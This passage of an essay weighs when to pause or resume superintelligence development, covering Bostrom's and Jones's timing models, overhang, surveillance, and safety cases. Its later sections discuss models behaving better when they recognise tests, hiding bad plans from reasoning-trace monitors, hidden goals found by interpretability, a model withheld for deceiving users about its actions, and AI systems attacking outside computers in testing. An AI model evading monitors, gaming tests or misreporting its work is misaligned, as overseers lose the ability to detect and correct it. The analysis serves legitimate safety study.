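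That calculation compares launching now with never launching. It doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97 per cent risk if waiting could lower it, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. He assumes that people die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and that safety research shrinks the risk at a constant rate *r*. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

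*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
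| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense in this model when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A short delay is enough if research goes very fast, and if it goes very slowly, people die during the wait while the risk falls only slightly.

The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which he derives from an average of 40 remaining years of life. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because most people are still fairly young. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of the 8 months in the table. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but even a rate of 1 per cent gives more than 8 years.

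The results also depend on how people value the future. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and research can't reduce it. In the basic model, people should launch at once. If they discount future years by 3 per cent a year, they should never launch. If they discount at that rate but life after launch would be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to become superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, building the system takes five years, during which the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for nearly four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

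If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause in this scenario is about nine months, beginning once the system exists. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the earlier work could also be sped up, the best plan at 20 per cent would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause.

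He also considers what happens if nobody knows the risk but researchers can test for it. The best policy is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the model's five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average wait after the system exists from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk that launching it kills everyone from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent, which is still about one in six.

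Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. One danger is that a pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause again when it would help.

A more basic weakness in his advice is that catastrophe in his models can happen only at launch. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI systems can attack outside computers during training and testing. If a system capable of becoming superintelligent could escape while researchers were studying it, rushing to build it and pausing afterwards would expose everyone to the danger before the pause began.

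### What Bostrom's critics say

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Surgeons ask their patients before operating, and Häggström thinks developers should likewise get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before launching superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

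Halting development also imposes a decision on people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who will die before the halt ends. But those who survive the halt can still choose whether to launch the AI, a choice that a catastrophic launch would take away.

Other critics argue that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter mentions parents who want their children to be happy and people who don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that love for family can also be a reason to want superintelligence sooner, as it is for people with elderly parents. This answers the point about families fairly well, but not the point about the end of the world, because a person can accept her own death much more easily if she expects humanity to continue.

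Another commenter asks why Bostrom gives so little attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but notes that it has been slow. Less powerful AI might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

Bostrom says he does not fully endorse the view that only existing people matter, and treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics. He also says that voters and governments give very little weight to people in the distant future. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

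### If future generations count

Delay is easier to justify for someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live. Deaths during a delay are a terrible loss on this view too, but other people will be born, and humanity can still have a long future. If that future would last a million years, starting it a year late would lose about a millionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it.

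The break-even rule has the same form, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI will destroy humanity's future. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and the risk from AI is 20 per cent, a year's delay needs to cut the AI risk by only about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, delay remains worthwhile for about 29 years, compared with roughly a decade under the rule for people now alive.

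*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. If the other risks are larger, delay tends to increase the total, because superintelligence might have protected people from engineered viruses and other dangerous inventions. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Counting future generations therefore does not mean waiting until the risk is zero.

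But it can make tiny reductions in risk look enormously valuable. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally. He now says the same, more strongly, about Bostrom's paper on timing. Both calculations can imply that extreme sacrifices are worthwhile, based on numbers that nobody knows well.

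On this view, an endless delay would be very harmful because it could lead to permanent stagnation. Bostrom illustrates this with a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. People might postpone the launch each time its date arrived, for reasons that seemed good at the time. Competition among several developers would probably prevent this, but a single international authority could postpone the launch indefinitely.

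### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his first model, using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction each year. Jones finds that people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth *g* ÷ δ times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, which gives 10 times in this case. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times the average person's annual consumption, so some use of AI is worthwhile.

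How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as they get richer. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead has an upper limit, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they will be 57 per cent richer and will have accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use AI at all under either assumption, because *g* ÷ δ is then 5, less than 6.

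In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. He calculates the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and a γ of 1.01 is almost the same as logarithmic utility.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
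| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already live well don't gain much from more consumption. Longer life justifies a far larger risk, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, and their value falls more slowly than that of extra money.

Jones also tries giving future people more weight. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen life. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives. Jones is comparing AI with never having it, so this result doesn't contradict the case for long delays. If people could have the same benefits after a ten-year delay, the loss from waiting would be small compared with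 the value of a long future.

Jones's other results have the same limit. In his model, a 20 per cent risk is acceptable if the cutoff is 29 per cent, but people should still wait if another year would lower the risk to 18 per cent. He acknowledges that delay might be best until the risk can't fall much further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. After an August 2025 correction to Houlden's code, some pause was optimal in cases where his original results had none.

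People can also spend money to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases it considers, even without counting future generations. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Spending on research would also make a pause more useful, because the risk would fall further during it.

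### A jump when the halt ends

A halt might make AI more dangerous later if chips and ideas pile up while nobody is allowed to use them. Suppose that each year the supply of chips doubles and training becomes three times as efficient. After a two-year halt, developers could train a model with 36 times as much effective compute as before. Without the halt, they would have reached that level through a series of models, and people would have had time to find faults in each one. Bostrom calls this build-up an overhang, and McAleese lists it among the factors that could raise the risk from AI.

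When the halt ended, developers would jump at most to the level they would have reached without it. The danger is that they would get there suddenly, and the extra safety research done during the halt might not make up for that. Governments can make the jump smaller. If factories stopped making training chips and limits on research slowed efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, the jump after two years would be a factor of 2.25 instead of 36. Governments could also raise the limits gradually when the halt ended.

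The problem is slight for a six-week pause, since the factor would be about 1.2 at the original rates. The objection is much more serious for a halt of several years that restricts training but lets chip production and research continue. If such a halt lasted long enough, people might be able to train superintelligence on home computers, and nobody could control that.

### Less careful rivals

If only some developers halt, one of the others may build the first superintelligence. Suppose the leading company's system carries a 20 per cent risk and its rival's 30 per cent, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of launching first. The overall risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30, or 21 per cent. A pause that cuts the leader's risk to 18 per cent lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of launching first stays below 25 per cent.

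A pause much shorter than the company's lead would probably meet that condition. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months. Anthropic's six-week delay may therefore have used up much of whatever lead the company had.

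Supporters of a halt can reply that rivals would slow down too, because they would have less of the leaders' work to copy. That would help during a short pause, but a country that stopped for years would still lose its lead.

A national halt could also push AI development towards less careful people in the same country. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move it from companies to the armed forces, which might be less open, more interested in destructive uses, and perhaps less skilled at alignment. An international agreement without such exemptions would avoid this if countries did not cheat.

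### Power and surveillance

Governments would need considerable power to enforce a long halt, and they might keep that power afterward. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could move the world in a totalitarian direction. A government that could decide who may use advanced AI might also reserve it for itself.

But unrestricted development could concentrate power too. One commenter on Bostrom's paper worries that rich and powerful people might make AI obey them and then dominate everyone else forever. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the danger of the world becoming stuck with harmful values or an authoritarian government as medium under either a global halt or continued development with little regulation, and as high if the United States races to dominate AI through a national project. MIRI supports a halt, so these ratings are hardly neutral, but they do suggest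 that the danger would remain without a halt.

A longer halt also requires more surveillance. For a pause of a few months, inspectors might only need to confirm that the largest data centres were not training new models. Over many years, algorithmic progress would force authorities to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips or restrict research. So the objection is weak against a short pause but grows stronger every year, unless governments keep dangerous hardware scarce.

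### Does safety research need stronger models?

Researchers might make little progress on alignment during a halt if they need more capable models to study. At the rates of progress in Bostrom's five-year scenario, researchers who spend 1.3 years studying the finished system would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 10.5 per cent. The same 1.3 years of work before the system exists would cut it only to about 18.7 per cent.

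Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers would also keep their existing models. Chen and colleagues used such models to find ways of correcting deception and other faults, and a ban on training stronger ones would not stop that work. But it might stop researchers from checking whether their methods work on stronger models, which is what they most need to know.

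Even slow progress may justify an early pause. If progress cuts a 20 per cent risk by 5 per cent a year, the risk falls by 1 percentage point in the first year, more than the 0.6 points the break-even rule requires. With Bostrom's higher death rate, the required cut is about 1.9 points, so the same pause is not worthwhile. If the halt itself slowed progress to 2.5 per cent a year, the risk would fall by only 0.5 points, too little to meet either threshold.

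This objection therefore depends more on when a pause happens than on who joins it. It is strongest against a long halt that begins well before anyone has a dangerous system, because researchers may run out of useful things to learn from weaker models. A late pause is least vulnerable to the objection, but it requires researchers to contain a potentially dangerous system while they study it.

### Short, long and unilateral pauses

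| Objection | Short pause by all leading developers | Long pause by all leading developers | Pause by one company or country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the end | Weak | Strong if chips and research continue | Weak, since rivals keep advancing gradually |
| Less careful rivals | Weak | Moderate, because cheating gets easier | Strong once the pause outlasts the lead |
| Power and surveillance | Weak | Strong | Weak for a company, moderate for a country |
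| Need for stronger models | Weak if late, moderate if early | Strong if early | Same as for a joint pause of equal length |

The short joint pause is the only option in the table without a strong objection, though it also gives researchers the least time. Bostrom suggests something similar for a case in which American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems. Neither side could risk stopping alone, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

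## How would anyone know that it was safe to resume?

If American and Chinese projects both stopped, and inspectors confirmed that their data centres were idle, someone would still have to decide when to restart them. An agreement can remove a developer's reason to launch a system it knows is unsafe, but it does nothing about a Type-0 danger, which comes from a mistake. The two governments could trust each other completely, wait ten years, and then restart together because they mistakenly believed that researchers had solved the problem.

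A long halt gives people many chances to make that mistake. Suppose a panel reviews the evidence every year and, while the problem remains unsolved, has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring it solved. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one wrong declaration is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The chance would be lower if the same experts looked at much the same evidence each time, because a panel that was right last year would probably be right again. But patients, investors and generals would all be pressing the panel to declare the problem solved, and it could end the halt by doing so just once.

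### A risk estimate is only as good as its argument

Ord and colleagues give a formula for how far to trust a reassuring estimate. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers also need to know how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe is if it is flawed.

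For example, a report might put the risk from a new AI system at one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a flaw would make the risk 10 per cent, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001.

The total risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If engineers improved the system until they could report a risk of one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1 per cent.

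A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe an influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

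The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. Physicists had been reassured that the Earth had survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The corrected estimate of the risk of catastrophe was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the argument behind such a figure has even a one in a billion chance of being flawed, we can learn very little about the actual risk from the figure.

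One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. That answer does not remove the worry about AI, because people can describe how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. The formula adds little to an estimate that is already high, such as Bengio's 20 per cent, but it becomes important when somebody claims to have made superintelligence very safe.

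A flaw in the safety argument also matters more for superintelligence than for the collider. When the collider argument turned out to have a gap, physicists still had little reason to expect a disaster. If an argument that a superintelligence is aligned fails, people are left with roughly the risk they feared before they heard it, which is high for a technology that is dangerous by default. The table gives the total risk when a report states a risk of one in a million.

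| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk of 0.1% if flawed | Risk of 10% if flawed | Risk of 50% if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

Suppose someone would accept a total risk of one in 10,000, and believes the risk would be 50 per cent if the argument for safety were flawed. They need an argument with no more than about a one in 5,000 chance of being flawed. A single argument about a new kind of machine is unlikely to be that reliable, but several arguments together might be. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that even if black holes didn't evaporate, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

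If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. If a tenth of the possible flaws are common to both, perhaps because both rely on the same tests, the chance rises to about one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

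### Three conditions for going ahead

Campaigners, researchers and a developer have each proposed conditions for continuing. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied. Scher and colleagues listed possible conditions for lifting the restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their case for safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

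| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | No rule for when agreement is broad enough |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, unanimously | Years of success with alignment, and agreement that the methods work | The halt limits the models researchers can study |
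| OpenAI | Senior staff, each with a veto | Documented safeguards, practices and investigations | The company judges its own case |

Many people support a prohibition today, but they have not said what would persuade them to end it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon among the early signatories, so its appeal is politically broad. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

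Scientific consensus would be hard to reach while experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. A consensus could also be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo were among the people best qualified to predict its yield, and they underestimated it. Much of the expertise in AI is inside companies that would profit from restarting, and a ban on research might leave fewer outsiders able to check their claims. Requiring public support is a separate safeguard because it gives people a say in a risk they would all bear, but voters would have to rely on the same experts. Even OpenAI accepts a version of this requirement for fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Today quotes it as saying that such self-improvement should depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as on human control.

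Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions, such as an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Since the Executive Council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place. This would protect the world if one government wrongly believed the danger was over, but not if both did.

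Researchers could probably build a record of success with existing models. Showing that their methods work on superintelligence would be much harder, because the draft forbids training the stronger models that would provide the best test. Scher and colleagues suggest a partial solution, a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution. The halt might then end with permission to build a slightly more capable model under supervision, long before anyone could declare superintelligence safe.

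The halt might also end for a reason unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may come to fear a secret project so much that they consider dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they did so, their decision would be Type-2a, and they would know that the conditions for resuming had not been met.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI gives aviation and nuclear power as examples, but treats safety cases of that standard as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings complexities that are hard to anticipate.

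Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

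Vetoes are a sensible precaution against a sincere mistake, because one careful person can stop a run. If four reviewers judged a run independently, and each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, all four would approve it only 0.16 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are much more likely to all make the same mistake.

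Developers can meet a condition of this kind, since OpenAI had introduced safety cases by mid-November. Its tests can also lead it to withhold a model. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always truthful with users about what it had done, according to reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz isn't sure that OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than present practice if the company carried it out in full.

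On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal builds on an essay in which Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Agreeing in advance is valuable because people may be tempted to lower the standard once an impressive model is waiting for approval.

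The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, used alongside other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

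### What tests can miss

All these conditions depend on tests at some point, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of real situations that allow it, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never takes the action in those. Researchers who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see one harmful action instead of ten. If the model recognised 99 per cent of tests, they would probably see none.

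This uncertainty already affects some of the most encouraging results, including the drop in covert actions after OpenAI's training and the better behaviour of Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's sandbox. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. But if a model notices a test without mentioning it, developers may not find out.

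They find out mainly by reading the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a task before acting. The traces also help monitors catch bad plans, but Altman and Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. They want the first threshold to focus on this problem.

A model that writes down fewer of its bad plans could look safer than it is. A monitor might catch 95 per cent of the bad plans that a model writes down. If the model writes down 80 per cent of its bad plans, the monitor catches 76 per cent of the total. If a later model has just as many bad plans but writes down only 40 per cent, the monitor catches 38 per cent. The developer would see half as many alerts and might conclude that the new model was safer.

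OpenAI advises developers to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders during training. A model that lost points for writing down a bad plan might learn to stop writing it down and carry it out anyway. Hiding the reasoning helps keep it an accurate record of the model's plans, but a more capable model might not need to write its plans down at all.

### What audits and interpretability could add

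On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the arrangement. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
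2. Demanding tests do not lead them to attempt it.
3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they did, their reasoning would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, since a clean record means little if the models could have hidden their attempts. The first claim is useful because it concerns what training rewarded, which researchers can examine without relying on how a model behaves when it may know that someone is watching.

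Goodfire will look inside the models. It works on interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers and activity inside it. If they could reliably identify a hidden goal that way, they could argue that a model was safe without relying on its behaviour or on what it wrote. Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about the field's progress by 2025. Researchers could sometimes find features inside a model that corresponded to particular behaviour, but they still didn't understand most of what it did.

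Even an imperfect check would help. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. A clean result from a check that detects 70 per cent of such goals and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models would lower that chance to about 3.6 per cent. A second clean result, from an independent and equally accurate check, would lower it to 1.2 per cent. Getting below one in ten thousand would take seven such results, and researchers don't have seven independent ways of looking for a hidden goal. They would also have to know how accurate the checks were. They can estimate this by planting goals in models and counting how many the auditors find, but a goal that arose by accident in a much more capable model might be harder to spot.

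Outsiders can at least notice mistakes that a company has reasons to overlook. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Learning by building

Some developers think that studying during a halt could never establish that superintelligence is safe, because people learn how to make a technology safe by building it. Researchers who spent 20 years studying today's models might understand them very well without learning whether a more capable model would be safe. If they instead built a slightly more capable one, they could see which of their predictions were wrong, fix the faults and write a better safety case for the next. OpenAI's thresholds follow this approach.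 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes another example from August, when the company used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment before its largest one.

Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict which step will produce a dangerous model. They also expect some alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Learning by building works for aircraft because investigators can study a crash and engineers can change the next design. It would work for AI if the first serious failure were small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found also matters here, because a long run of safe launches is less reassuring if an unsafe one would have left nobody to record it.

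Small risks also add up. If the safety case for each step has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and a flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent for each step and about 2 per cent over 20 steps. Taking steps half as large would double their number, so it would reduce the total risk only if it more than halved the risk of each step. It might well, since a smaller change is less likely to bring surprises and each result helps researchers prepare for the next. But developers can choose only how much computing and training to add, and they can't be sure that a small addition will produce a small increase in ability.

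Researchers could both wait and build in steps, as in the monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest. If the project began after a ten-year halt, its researchers could draw on ten more years of alignment work. They would face less commercial pressure to hurry than a company does, and could stop again if a result worried them. But the first model more capable than any before it would still be an experiment, and they would have to decide whether to run it without knowing the result.
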